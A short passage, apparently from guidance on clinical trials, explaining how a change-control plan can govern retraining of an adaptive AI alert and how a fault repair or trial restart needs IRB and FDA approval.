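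A similar plan would help in a trial. For example, it could allow the sponsor to retrain an alert every six months, provided that the new version misses no more cases than the old one on a fixed test set, both overall and in each hospital. The plan should name the person who decides whether the new version has passed and explain how the analysis will treat data from each version. Without such limits, an IRB cannot know what it is approving when a system keeps learning.

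The plan cannot describe in advance how to repair an unforeseen fault, but it can set the procedure, including who switches the system off, which tests a repair must pass and how quickly the IRB will meet. Even a repair that follows the plan exactly does not replace the approvals needed for a restart. If the sponsor has terminated the heart failure trial because the missed emergencies posed an unreasonable risk, FDA and the IRB must both agree before it resumes.
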